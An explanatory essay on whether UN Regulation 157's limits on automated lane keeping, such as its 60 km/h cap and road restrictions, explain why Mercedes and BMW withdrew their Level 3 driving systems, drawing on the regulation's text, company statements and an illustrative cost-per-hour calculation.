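# Was UN Regulation 157 too restrictive for Level 3 driving to be deployed?

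## What Level 3 means and what Regulation 157 allows

UN Regulation 157 is an international technical rule for cars that can drive themselves on motorway-like roads while the person behind the wheel looks away. It covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake without further input and prompt the driver to take over when they can no longer continue. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and was the first binding international rule for this kind of automation, which engineers call Level 3. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

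BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, said the final vote on Regulation 157 in June 2020 gave the first Level 3 systems the international framework they needed for approval. Few carmakers then sought approval, and by 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW had dropped Level 3 from their renewed flagship models. One explanation is that the regulation allowed only traffic-jam speeds on a narrow class of roads, which was too restrictive. Testing this explanation requires checking the regulation's text, because some limits on these cars may come from the carmaker rather than the UN.

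Regulation 157 is no longer the UN's only rule on automated driving. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved separate global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Who watches the road and who must respond

SAE, an engineering standards body, defines the levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (current edition 2026). They run from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive in any conditions that a human could. Regulation 157 concerns the middle of this scale, where the levels differ in who watches the road while the system is on and who must act when the system cannot handle a situation.

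| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time | The driver, whether or not a warning comes |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The system | The driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The system | The system |

The car industry uses "Level 2+" for advanced Level 2 systems, which often let drivers take their hands off the wheel. SAE's scale has no such level, and drivers using these systems must still watch the road. A different UN rule, Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems (DCAS), covers them (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024).

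NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the scale more plainly in *Levels of Automation*. Level 2 is "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 is "system drives, you ride". At Level 3, the system drives but the person must stay available to take over on request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines that person's role. (DDT is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving.) A fallback-ready user is qualified and able to drive, and is receptive to the system's requests and to failures that are obvious without an alert. On taking over, the user becomes the driver again. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a fallback-ready user.

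SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, regardless of what people do. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. Reading a phone while using a Level 2 system therefore does not make it Level 3. The level also applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later.

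The "set conditions" in the table are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the system may be active. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. A higher level does not imply a larger domain. A Level 4 robotaxi may work only in part of one city, while a Level 3 car could in principle work on every motorway on a continent. Most of the argument over Regulation 157 is about the size of the domain.

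### How type approval works

Regulation 157 works through type approval, in which an authority in a participating country, not the UN, certifies a vehicle model before sale. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), which is the original text with one early supplement, sets out the procedure. A carmaker applies to the authority and submits design documents and a representative vehicle. A testing body called a technical service conducts or witnesses the tests. If the model meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise it.

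The tests include track scenarios and a drive in real traffic. The authority also audits the maker's argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk, including the hazard analysis and validation results, and spot-checks whether the car matches the paperwork. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated domain. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

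### The original limits on speed, lanes and roads

The original text covers passenger cars only. The negotiators agreed to that limit so they could finish on schedule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), which summarises a later proposal to add goods vehicles.

Paragraph 5.2.3.1 sets the speed limit at 60 km/h. Traffic on most motorways moves faster than that unless there is congestion, so the limit made the system a feature for traffic jams. The drafters evidently expected this, because the United Nations text includes the return of normal traffic flow, with all vehicles moving faster than 60 km/h, among the extra situations that a technical service may examine.

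The speed at which the system can safely operate depends on how far ahead its sensors can detect obstacles. Paragraph 5.2.4 requires the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system may be active, and paragraph 7.1.1 requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that the regulation does not class as an emergency manoeuvre, it needs v²/2a, or about 28 metres, to stop. That leaves only 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to recognise the obstacle and start braking. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a higher limit would have required sensors with a considerably longer range.

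The car also must not cross a lane marking (paragraph 5.2.1), and the paragraph for lane changes, 5.2.6, contains only the word "Reserved". A car that came up behind a broken-down lorry could stop and hand control back to the driver, but it could not go round the lorry.

Paragraph 6.2.3(g) permits the system only on roads "where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited" and whose design physically separates the two directions of traffic. The clause does not use the word "motorway", so a dual carriageway with a central barrier also qualifies if the law keeps pedestrians and cyclists off it. Ordinary city streets, country roads and roads with only painted lines between the directions do not qualify. The regulation's introduction is slightly stricter than the clause, since it also describes roads designed to keep traffic from cutting across the car's path. If the car leaves a qualifying road,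 the system must ask the driver to take over.

### Pedestrians on a road without pedestrians

Clause 6.2.3(g) describes the road and does not exempt an ALKS from coping with people on foot, who do turn up on motorways when they get out of broken-down cars or work on the carriageway. Under paragraph 5.2.5.3, the car must avoid a collision with an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it. If the pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h and the expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the car's centreline, the car must avoid the collision at every speed up to the maximum at which the system may operate.

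The prescribed track tests are based on the same reasoning. The technical service must test the car with a stationary pedestrian dummy, with a crossing one, and in the harder case where the car in front swerves away and reveals a pedestrian standing in the lane.

The word "unobstructed" is important because paragraph 5.2.5.4 allows for cases where the system may not be able to avoid a collision, such as when someone steps out from behind a lorry at the last moment. Even then, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. Where the text gives no specific figure, paragraph 5.2.7 requires the system to minimise the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

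The rule for cars that cut in shows how exact these requirements can be. The system must avoid hitting a slower car that moves into its lane if the time to collision, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed between the two cars. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Suppose the other car is 20 km/h slower, or 5.6 m/s. The threshold is then 0.46 + 0.35, or about 0.81 seconds, which at that closing speed is a gap of some 4.5 metres. With any larger gap, a collision counts as a failure of the system. Requirements of this sort do not restrict where the car may drive. They do add to what a maker has to build and prove before it may drive there at all.

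### Rain, darkness and the limits that makers declare

Regulation 157 does not forbid driving in rain or at night, though both often appear in lists of what it forbids. The driver can activate the system only if "the environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation" (paragraph 6.2.3(e)), but this clause sets no threshold for rainfall, temperature or light. Paragraph 5.2.3.2 requires the car to adapt its speed to conditions, with inclement weather as one of its two examples, which would be pointless if the system could not be used in bad weather.

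Paragraph 7.1.3 covers sensors that lose range in fog, spray or glare. The manufacturer must build in strategies to detect the loss and compensate for it, and must describe them for assessment. The regulation's examples include refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver, and slowing down when visibility is too low. All of these are acceptable in principle, so a system can comply whether it slows the car in heavy rain or returns control to the driver as soon as rain starts.

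The definitions probably help explain the misunderstanding. Paragraph 2.5 defines an unplanned event as one that the system cannot know of in advance and that requires it to call the driver back, and gives "inclement weather" as an example. This example is better understood, alongside the clauses on speed and sensor range, as covering weather that the particular system cannot handle, but on its own it looks like a ban on driving in the rain.

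Level 3 systems are therefore subject to two kinds of limit. A written limit, such as the 60 km/h ceiling or the definition of permitted roads, is in the text of the regulation, applies to every manufacturer and changes only when the UN amends the text. A declared limit, such as operating only by day or only on dry roads, is one that a manufacturer sets for its own system and documents for approval. The United Nations information form, which becomes part of the approval, has an entry for the operating domain that covers speed, road type, country, environment and road conditions. An annex adds time of day, traffic and weather to the conditions that may define the domain, all "within the boundaries fixed by this Regulation".

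The text of Regulation 157 caps speed at 60 km/h. Within that cap, the manufacturer declares a "specified maximum speed", the highest at which the system operates in optimum conditions. During a journey, the system selects a "maximum operational speed" to suit what its sensors and the surroundings permit. If it will not go above 40 km/h in drizzle, that limit comes from the system rather than the UN cap.

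The approval process still covers the declared limits. The authority must be satisfied that the system is free from unreasonable risk within the declared domain, and the technical service must check that the driver cannot activate it outside that domain. This gives manufacturers a reason to declare a narrow domain. A manufacturer that excludes rain, for example, must show that the car detects rain and hands over safely, which is probably easier than showing that it drives safely in rain. To widen the domain later, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which may require further tests.

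Regulation 157 did not prohibit Level 3 driving at night or in the rain. But it set the standard of proof for including those conditions in a system's operating domain, and a demanding standard can shrink the domain just as a ban can. The text alone doesn't show how far that happened, which makes it hard to divide responsibility for a small domain between the regulator and the carmaker.

### Handing control back

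A transition demand is the system's request that the driver take back control. A motorway exit, roadworks, a missing lane marking, a system fault or an unbuckled seat belt can trigger one. If the system knows of an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before getting there if the driver doesn't respond.

The driver may look away but must remain available to take over. The car has to confirm this from at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. The driver therefore cannot sleep or leave the seat for more than a second. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens must stop as soon as a transition demand begins.

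The system keeps driving while the demand lasts. The alert begins with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights flashing. In the original text, the car stays in its lane during this manoeuvre and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

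The automatic stop may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand, unless the system or the vehicle has failed severely, in which case it may begin at once. The 10 seconds are a minimum wait, though people sometimes treat them as the time that a driver has to become ready. In the ordinary case, a car that holds 60 km/h covers about 167 metres in those 10 seconds, and the system is still responsible for avoiding collisions.

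When the driver takes over, the car returns to manual driving. Paragraph 6.2.6 forbids the car from switching automatically to a system that continuously steers or controls speed, so a driver who wants Level 2 assistance after the traffic jam has to turn it on separately.

A car that can stop itself may still be Level 3 rather than Level 4. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the SAE standard, explained why in SAE's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, an interview in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). A Level 3 car may sometimes deal with a failure by itself, for example by pulling over where there is a hard shoulder, but it cannot guarantee that it will always reach a condition of minimal risk. Her example is a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. An ALKS under the original rules is a clear example of such a Level 3 system. It must always be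 able to come to a halt, but it may stop in a live motorway lane, and drivers who respond in time make that outcome rare.

The 2022 amendment, in force since January 2023 and set out in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the speed limit to 130 km/h for cars that meet additional conditions. Even in an approved car, drivers may look away from the road only if national law permits it. National law also decides who pays after a crash.

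## Which cars were approved, and why they were withdrawn

Mercedes-Benz and BMW appear to be the only carmakers that sold Level 3 cars under Regulation 157. Honda leased a small number in Japan under earlier national rules. Audi and Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, each announced a system and dropped it before any customer could use it.

| Car and system | Approval | Launch | Price | End |
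|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8, Traffic Jam Pilot | None | Never | – | Audi gave up the plan in spring 2020 |
| Honda Legend, Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan's transport ministry, November 2020 | March 2021, lease only | 11 million yen for the whole car | Honda stopped making the Legend around the end of 2021 |
| Mercedes S-Class and EQS, Drive Pilot | Germany's KBA, December 2021 | May 2022 | €5,000–7,000 for three years | Mercedes dropped it from the renewed S-Class in January 2026 |
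| BMW 7 Series, Personal Pilot L3 | For Germany; BMW's launch notice gives no date | March 2024 | €6,000 including VAT at launch | BMW dropped it from the renewed 7 Series in April 2026 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | None known | Never | – | Stellantis shelved it in 2025 |

### Audi and Honda, before the regulation

In 2017, Audi presented its A8 saloon with a system designed to do all the driving at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a central barrier. Authorities had no international rule under which they could approve it. Audi dropped the plan about two months before the UN vote on Regulation 157, citing the lack of a legal framework.

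The A8 therefore shows what happened without a rule, but it cannot show whether Regulation 157 was too strict. Audi had chosen to limit its system to 60 km/h and divided motorways three years before the UN negotiators adopted much the same conditions. Its engineers may have been guessing what regulators would accept, but the similarity makes it harder to argue that officials limited the industry to traffic-jam systems when it was ready to sell faster ones.

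Japan brought its own safety standards for automated driving into force in April 2020, and its transport ministry approved the Honda Legend that November, two months before Regulation 157 took effect. Honda offered 100 cars, on lease and only in Japan. It fixed that number in advance, so the figure reflects how many cars the company was willing to put on the road and is a poor guide to demand. Honda later ended the whole Legend model, not only the Level 3 version, so the car's disappearance is weak evidence about Level 3 in particular.

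### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved Drive Pilot in December 2021, as The Drive reported, about eleven months after Regulation 157 came into force. Mercedes began selling the system in Germany in May 2022, according to Fortune (2024). Accounts that date Drive Pilot to 2021 probably refer to its approval.

According to The Drive, buyers in Germany could use the feature on 8,197 miles (about 13,200 km) of public highway, roughly the length of the entire autobahn system. It stayed off for most of a journey because it needed a particular combination of traffic, speed and weather. Mercedes later took it to the United States, where the California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle licensing agency, issued a permit in June 2023.

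Mercedes sold access for a fixed period, and Fortune gave the European price as €5,000 to €7,000 for three years, or about €1,700 to €2,300 a year. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives a higher range of €5,000 to €9,000. Tax may explain most of the gap, since adding Germany's 19% VAT to €7,000 gives €8,330, but neither outlet specifies whether its figures include it.

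At the end of 2024 the KBA approved Drive Pilot for speeds of up to 95 km/h. Before that change, the Australian motoring site carsales had reported that Mercedes expected to reach 130 km/h by 2030. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the updated S-Class would launch without Drive Pilot. Mercedes confirmed this and described the decision as a pause. The revised EQS has also lost the feature, according to 快科技.

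### BMW Personal Pilot L3

BMW had hoped to introduce Level 3 before Mercedes. It had pledged to offer the feature in the iX, an electric SUV due in showrooms in November 2021, but that June it postponed the feature to an unspecified date. Fortune (2021) reported that BMW cited safety concerns. Regulation 157 was already in force, so the obstacle that had stopped Audi no longer existed.

The system finally appeared in the 7 Series. Customers could order it from December 2023 for cars built from March 2024, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. BMW offered it only in Germany and excluded two electric versions of the car. It worked at up to 60 km/h, although the 2022 amendment had allowed 130 km/h for more than a year by then. BMW presented it as the first system of its kind that drivers could also use in the dark.

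Sources differ on the price of this option. BMW's launch notice gave €6,000 including VAT, and heise's *Autonomous Driving* and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* repeated the €6,000 figure in early 2026. BMWBlog, a site that covers the brand, reported in March 2026 that BMW listed the option in Germany at €5,110, but did not specify whether that included tax.

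VAT could explain most of the difference between the two figures. At 19%, a price of €6,000 with tax is about €5,042 without it, which is €68 less than €5,110. If €5,110 excludes tax, the full price had risen to about €6,081. If it includes tax, BMW had cut the price by 15%. A small rise seems more likely, since neither German outlet reported a cut, though they may have reused the launch price. A buyer paid between about €5,100 and €6,100, on a car that costs more than €100,000 in Germany.

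The German trade weekly Automobilwoche reported in February 2026 that BMW would leave Personal Pilot L3 out of the renewed 7 Series. BMW confirmed this in March, in a question-and-answer session after its annual conference.

Both German companies withdrew Level 3 when they gave the car that had it a mid-life update. Such an update brings new electronics and software, so keeping the feature would probably have meant developing and validating much of the system again. Each company had to decide whether to pay for a second generation, knowing by then how the first had sold.

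### Stellantis, and how complete the count is

The market analysts S&P Global (2026) report that Stellantis shelved AutoDrive in 2025, citing high cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest. They group Stellantis with BMW and Mercedes as companies that went to market with well-publicised Level 3 plans, although Stellantis never launched its system.

The count of two carmakers under Regulation 157 is fairly reliable for Germany. Heise wrote in February 2026 that only BMW and Mercedes offered Level 3 there, and S&P Global lists only Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic as having brought the UN's expanded Level 3 rules into national law. The count is less certain for the other countries that apply the regulation, because it depends on what carmakers chose to announce, and a company that obtained an approval but never used it could be missing. The number of approvals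 is also a poor measure of deployment, because one approved system can go into several models, as Drive Pilot did, and an approval doesn't show how many cars were sold with the system.

Neither Mercedes nor BMW gave sales figures when it explained its withdrawal, so "low demand" could mean that one buyer in ten chose the option or one in a thousand. The statements also don't show whether a larger share of S-Class buyers chose it after the speed limit rose from 60 to 95 km/h. That comparison would have directly tested whether the speed limit put customers off.

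### The reasons that the companies gave

Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller told The Verge that the company did not want to offer a system that "customer-wise, doesn't have much benefits", according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mueller added that a system with "much more customer benefit" would follow in two or three years.

The evidence that Mercedes also cited cost is weaker. Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Mueller called development costs high. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but it is a paraphrase, while his remark about benefit is a direct quotation.

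Mercedes did cite regulation, but its complaint was about the patchwork of national and state law rather than a UN limit that was too low. Company representatives told WardsAuto that they had reassessed both the value to customers and the American regulatory environment, where a carmaker must deal with Level 3 state by state. Mueller also suggested that Drive Pilot might return, combined with the newer assistance system, once the regulatory environment was more favourable, according to TechYes' *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report. The surrounding passage is about the few places where drivers could legally use the system, which were one country in Europe and certain highways in two American states.

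In February, a BMW spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand as reasons for the withdrawal, heise reported. In March, Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said the company had realised that "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". He did not rule out a return. "As soon as we have business models that are feasible, we will pursue them", BMWBlog quoted him as saying.

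Post's answer sounds like a single reason, but profit depends on several things at once. Suppose that a carmaker sells N cars with the option at price p, that each one costs v in extra hardware, support and expected accident claims, and that development, validation and approval cost a fixed sum F. Then

profit = N × (p − v) − F

A narrow operating domain makes the feature less useful, which lowers N or the price that customers will accept. Expensive sensors raise v, and so does taking responsibility for crashes. A demanding approval process raises F, and having only one country to sell in keeps N small however good the system is. N also falls if a cheaper assistance system in the same showroom satisfies most buyers. Each of the rival explanations for the retreat from Level 3 can be described as a problem of demand and profitability, so Post's statement is probably true but does not support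 one of them over the others.

The remarks about limited benefit are more informative. Customers judge a feature by how often they can use it, which depends on the operating domain. By saying that the benefit was too small, BMW and Mercedes both concede that the domain was too small for the feature to sell. They do not say whether the UN's written limits or their own declared limits kept the domain that small.

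### What the companies left out

Neither BMW nor Mercedes cited liability as a reason for its withdrawal. S&P Global's analysts, however, consider it the main reason why Level 3 and advanced Level 2 have diverged, because the manufacturer is liable once a Level 3 system is driving.

The omission of liability is weak evidence that it was unimportant, because carmakers have good reason not to mention it. A company that said it feared paying for crashes would cast doubt on its own engineering and might unsettle owners who still use the system. Blaming weak demand leaves the technology's reputation intact. Both companies were also about to launch replacements, and saying that customers had little interest in the outgoing feature helped their sales pitch.

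Some of what they said is harder to dismiss as public relations because it reflected badly on their own companies. Post told journalists and investors that a heavily advertised feature had not made money, which companies do not usually volunteer. BMW had earlier cited safety when it dropped Level 3 from the iX in 2021, months after the regulation took effect. That meant admitting the system was not ready, when BMW could easily have blamed slow lawmakers.

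Outside accounts often mix the manufacturers' stated reasons with the writer's own. Electrive, for example, attributes BMW's decision to expensive lidar (laser-based distance sensors) and to the system being unusable at normal motorway speeds, which is plausible but goes beyond the spokesperson's brief remarks. Dnistran writes that regulation limited Drive Pilot's abilities, then describes the American version as restricted by speed, weather and daylight. Of these, Regulation 157 caps only speed, and it did not apply to the American cars.

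Dnistran also mentions a supplier problem that may have contributed. Mercedes ended a lidar contract with the American company Luminar in 2024 because Luminar did not meet its requirements, and Luminar later went bankrupt. Mercedes has not linked this to the withdrawal, and BMW made the same decision within weeks with no such dispute on record, so the supplier problem is unlikely to be the main cause.

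S&P Global judges that the early systems worked technically but were "commercially unsustainable". The companies' statements support the commercial judgement. The evidence that the systems worked is that the KBA approved them and that the companies, not the authorities, took them off sale.

### Whether Mercedes will return to Level 3

Mercedes gave conflicting accounts of its plans during 2026. At the launch of the renewed S-Class in January, SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported that the consumer version would have Level 3 by the end of the year. This contradicted both Mueller's estimate of two or three years and heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, which said Level 3 would almost certainly not return in this generation of the car. The new S-Class reached American buyers in November without Level 3.

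In June, Georges Massing, who leads automated driving at Mercedes, gave the clearest promise of a return. "No, we are not giving up on Level 3", he told Dickmann in an interview for the trade newsletter Driving Vision News. He said feedback on Drive Pilot had been very positive, but customers wanted it to offer more. His team was working on a version that drivers could use at up to 130 km/h, more often and in different weather, and he expected it within the next few years. WardsAuto had described the same plan in February.

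In November Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, appeared to contradict him at a press round table. The American magazine Road & Track published Burzer's remarks, and other outlets repeated them, including Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*, in Ukrainian, and 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前,将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026), in Chinese. Both report that Mercedes now intends to concentrate on Level 2, skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars no earlier than about 2030.

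Burzer's direct quotes in these outlets are milder. He says only that a company that enters a market too early sometimes finds it still has to work out what the customer wants. The plan to skip Level 3 appears as the reporters' paraphrase. The outlets all draw on the same round table, so repeated headlines about the plan are not additional evidence for it.

Burzer may have announced a change of plan, in which case his statement should carry more weight than Massing's, because he is more senior and spoke more recently. He may equally have been talking about the American market, or about the order in which Mercedes will put its engineers to work, and a reporter may have turned that into a decision to skip Level 3. Both men could also be right, since a faster Drive Pilot could go on sale in 2028 or 2029, before any Level 4 car that a private customer can buy. For now, Massing's account is better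 supported, because he gave it at length in direct answer to the question and it matches what Mueller and WardsAuto reported earlier in the year.

Which of them is right matters for judging the regulation. Massing's plan assumes that customers will pay for Level 3 once it works at normal motorway speeds and in more kinds of weather, which would mean the first version's main fault was its small domain. If Mercedes has instead decided to skip Level 3, it did so nearly four years after the UN began to allow 130 km/h, so raising the regulation's speed limit was not enough to keep it interested.

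## The case that the regulation's limits deterred carmakers

The main argument against Regulation 157 is that drivers buy Level 3 for the time it frees, and the 60 km/h limit left them very little. They could use the system only in traffic jams, yet its sensors, computers and duplicate brakes cost nearly the same however rarely drivers used them. The first products therefore could not recover their costs, and their poor sales discouraged carmakers from developing better ones. A related complaint is that many countries recognise an approval under the regulation, but few of them changed their traffic laws to let drivers look away.

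### Who blames the regulation

Carmakers have seldom blamed the 60 km/h limit in public. The clearest official criticism came from Germany, which had led the drafting with Japan. Less than three months after the regulation took effect, the German government's report to parliament, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), called the regulation's scope restricted. The transport ministry wanted drivers to be able to use Level 3 systems for more of their time on motorways.

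Germany proposed a 130 km/h limit and automatic lane changes in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. Eleven delegations, including those of France, Britain, China and the European Commission, broadly supported the proposals, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support them. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. At the same meeting, OICA, the world association of carmakers, proposed opening the regulation to heavy vehicles.

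The title of *How to secure delivery of ALKS new UN Regulation?* (2019), by OICA and the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, shows that the industry was pressing the UN's vehicle forum to finish the regulation a year before the vote. Mercedes welcomed the result. A company representative told HERE Technologies, a digital map maker, that approval rules for Level 3 varied greatly around the world and that harmonising them on the basis of the UN regulation would be very welcome. Mercedes would be unlikely to want other countries to follow the regulation if it thought the text unworkable.

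Other critics object to the narrow operating domain but do not blame the UN for it. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the narrow domain and a €6,000 price kept BMW's system a novelty for most buyers. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who run the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, say in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that an eyes-off system that works only up to 40 mph (64 km/h) is not useful.

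Some complaints about regulation concern places where Regulation 157 does not apply. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, blames regulatory frameworks for limiting eyes-off driving, but the article describes only restrictions on the American version of Drive Pilot. In *BMW's $6,400 Level 3 Automated Driving System Goes Live Next Year*, Dnistran (2023) asked whether Personal Pilot would go on sale in the United States, and BMW's spokesperson cited "limited deployment possibilities" there.

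### What buyers pay for

Audi and Mercedes both promoted Level 3 as a way to give drivers time. Rupert Stadler, then Audi's chief executive, said customer research had shown that time was the most valuable commodity, according to CarAdvice's *Audi CEO*. Ola Källenius, who heads Mercedes, told customers in 2021 that they would "win back time", as Fortune reported. These sales pitches show that the companies hoped buyers would pay for time, but not how much buyers would pay.

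Both men were talking about traffic jams. Stadler cited drivers stuck in Los Angeles and São Paulo, and Källenius contrasted sitting back with the aggravation of slow traffic. They evidently thought a jam system was worth selling, and with some reason. Many drivers would pay more to escape an hour of stop-and-go traffic than an hour of easy cruising, so simply counting hours undervalues a jam system.

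The count also leaves out how long each stretch lasts, which is a weakness of jam systems. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that a useful system must allow long, continuous periods of use, so that an ordinary commute involves entering and leaving its operating domain only once. Their minimum is motorway driving at up to 80 mph (about 130 km/h), including the slip roads. A 40 mph system would return control to the driver whenever the car ahead exceeded that speed, and they consider such frequent handovers a safety risk as well as a nuisance.

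Mobileye has an interest in setting the standard at that level, because it sells a hands-off system that the driver must supervise and presents it as the foundation for eyes-off driving later. But the point about interruptions still holds, because six separate five-minute breaks from driving are less useful than an unbroken half hour to someone answering emails or watching a film.

### How many hours a 60 km/h limit leaves

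*ALKS*, a guidance page from the Dutch approval authority RDW, describes the 60 km/h version as primarily a traffic jam assistant. A driver could use it on an empty motorway, but few would want to travel there at 60 km/h.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

usable hours = motorway hours × share at permitted speeds × share in suitable weather

Suppose a driver spends 150 hours a year on motorways, 10% of them below 60 km/h, and the weather is suitable 80% of the time. The system is then usable for 150 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 12 hours a year. Over four years that is 48 hours, so a €6,000 option costs €125 per hour of use. If all motorway speeds qualified, the driver would get 480 hours at €12.50 each. The €6,000 is a real price, but the other inputs are illustrative.

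The table varies those inputs but keeps the price and the four years the same. It assumes suitable weather 80% of the time unless stated otherwise.

| Driver and limits | Usable hours a year | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 motorway hours, 10% below 60 km/h | 12 | €125 |
| The same, but only in daylight (70% of those hours) | 8.4 | €179 |
| The same as the first row, but in any weather | 15 | €100 |
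| 300 motorway hours, 30% below 60 km/h | 72 | €21 |
| 150 motorway hours, all speeds | 120 | €12.50 |

On these figures, speed matters far more than weather or darkness. Making the system work in all weather cuts the cost per hour by a fifth, while removing the speed limit cuts it by nine-tenths. This is the best argument for blaming the regulation, because the regulation set the speed limit, whereas Mercedes itself declared the exclusions for heavy rain, frost, snow and darkness. Georges Massing, its head of automated driving, listed those exclusions in *Drive Pilot interview* (James, 2022).

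The 10% share is the least certain input and the one that matters most. A rough check is possible using a study for BASt, cited in the Bundesregierung's report, which estimated that fitting a jam system to every car would prevent 8% of motorway crashes. If 8% were also the share of motorway time spent below 60 km/h, the cost would be about €156 per usable hour. However, the share of crashes prevented is a poor substitute for the share of driving time, because crashes are not spread evenly over driving time and the system would not prevent every crash in a jam.

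Multiplying the shares also assumes that weather and congestion are unrelated. Rain and snow slow traffic, so jams are probably more common when a system with weather limits is unavailable. The number of usable hours may therefore be lower than calculated.

The feature made sense for some drivers, though not for the average one. The commuter in the fourth row pays about €21 an hour, which a busy executive might consider cheap. But carmakers offered Level 3 only on their most expensive models, so a buyer needed both a bad commute and the money for a luxury car. A small increase in the regulation's speed limit would not have been enough for the typical driver in the example. If that driver values a free hour at €20, they need 75 usable hours a year to justify paying €6,000 over four years, so 62.5% of their motorway time must be at permitted speeds.

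The European carmakers' association, ACEA, seems to have disregarded jam systems too. In its 2024 roadmap, ACEA expected automated private cars on highways from 2027, according to Girling, in *ACEA's roadmap for AVs emphasises global harmonisation*. By 2024, Mercedes had already been selling its jam system, Drive Pilot, for two years.

### Whether the same hardware could do more

Drive Pilot's history supports the claim that the hardware costs about the same however little drivers use it. When Mercedes raised the system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h, existing owners got the update free and needed no new components, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). The price stayed at €5,950 including VAT. Buyers of the 60 km/h version had therefore paid for equipment that could handle at least 95 km/h.

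That equipment included more than 35 sensors and duplicate electrical, steering and braking systems. A car needs such backups at any speed if nobody is watching the road. Development costs did not depend on how much the system was used either. Massing told James that no lidar on the market had offered both the necessary performance and the volumes a carmaker needs, so Mercedes had to develop one with a supplier.

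The claim is weaker at 130 km/h. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 28 metres from 60 km/h, so its sensors must detect obstacles much further away. German law already allowed 130 km/h when Mercedes announced the update. The company still expected to reach that speed only by the end of the decade, so the remaining step presumably required more than another software update.

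The figure of €12.50 an hour is therefore too low, because it assumes that a full-speed system would cost €6,000. But even at €12,000, such a system would cost €25 per usable hour, a fifth of the jam system's hourly cost.

### Whether weak sales held back better systems

The companies' explanations support the claim that the first products were unprofitable. It is harder to show that poor sales discouraged better ones, because carmakers have launched limited driving aids before and expanded them later. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at IHS Automotive, pointed out in Driverless' *Does the A8's 37.3 Mph Limit Mean Audi's Jumped the Shark* (2017) that Level 2 systems first worked only at low speeds and later at all speeds. Massing expected Drive Pilot to develop in the same way. However, Level 2 could probably survive a weak start more easily, because its backup is an attentive driver, who costs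 the carmaker nothing.

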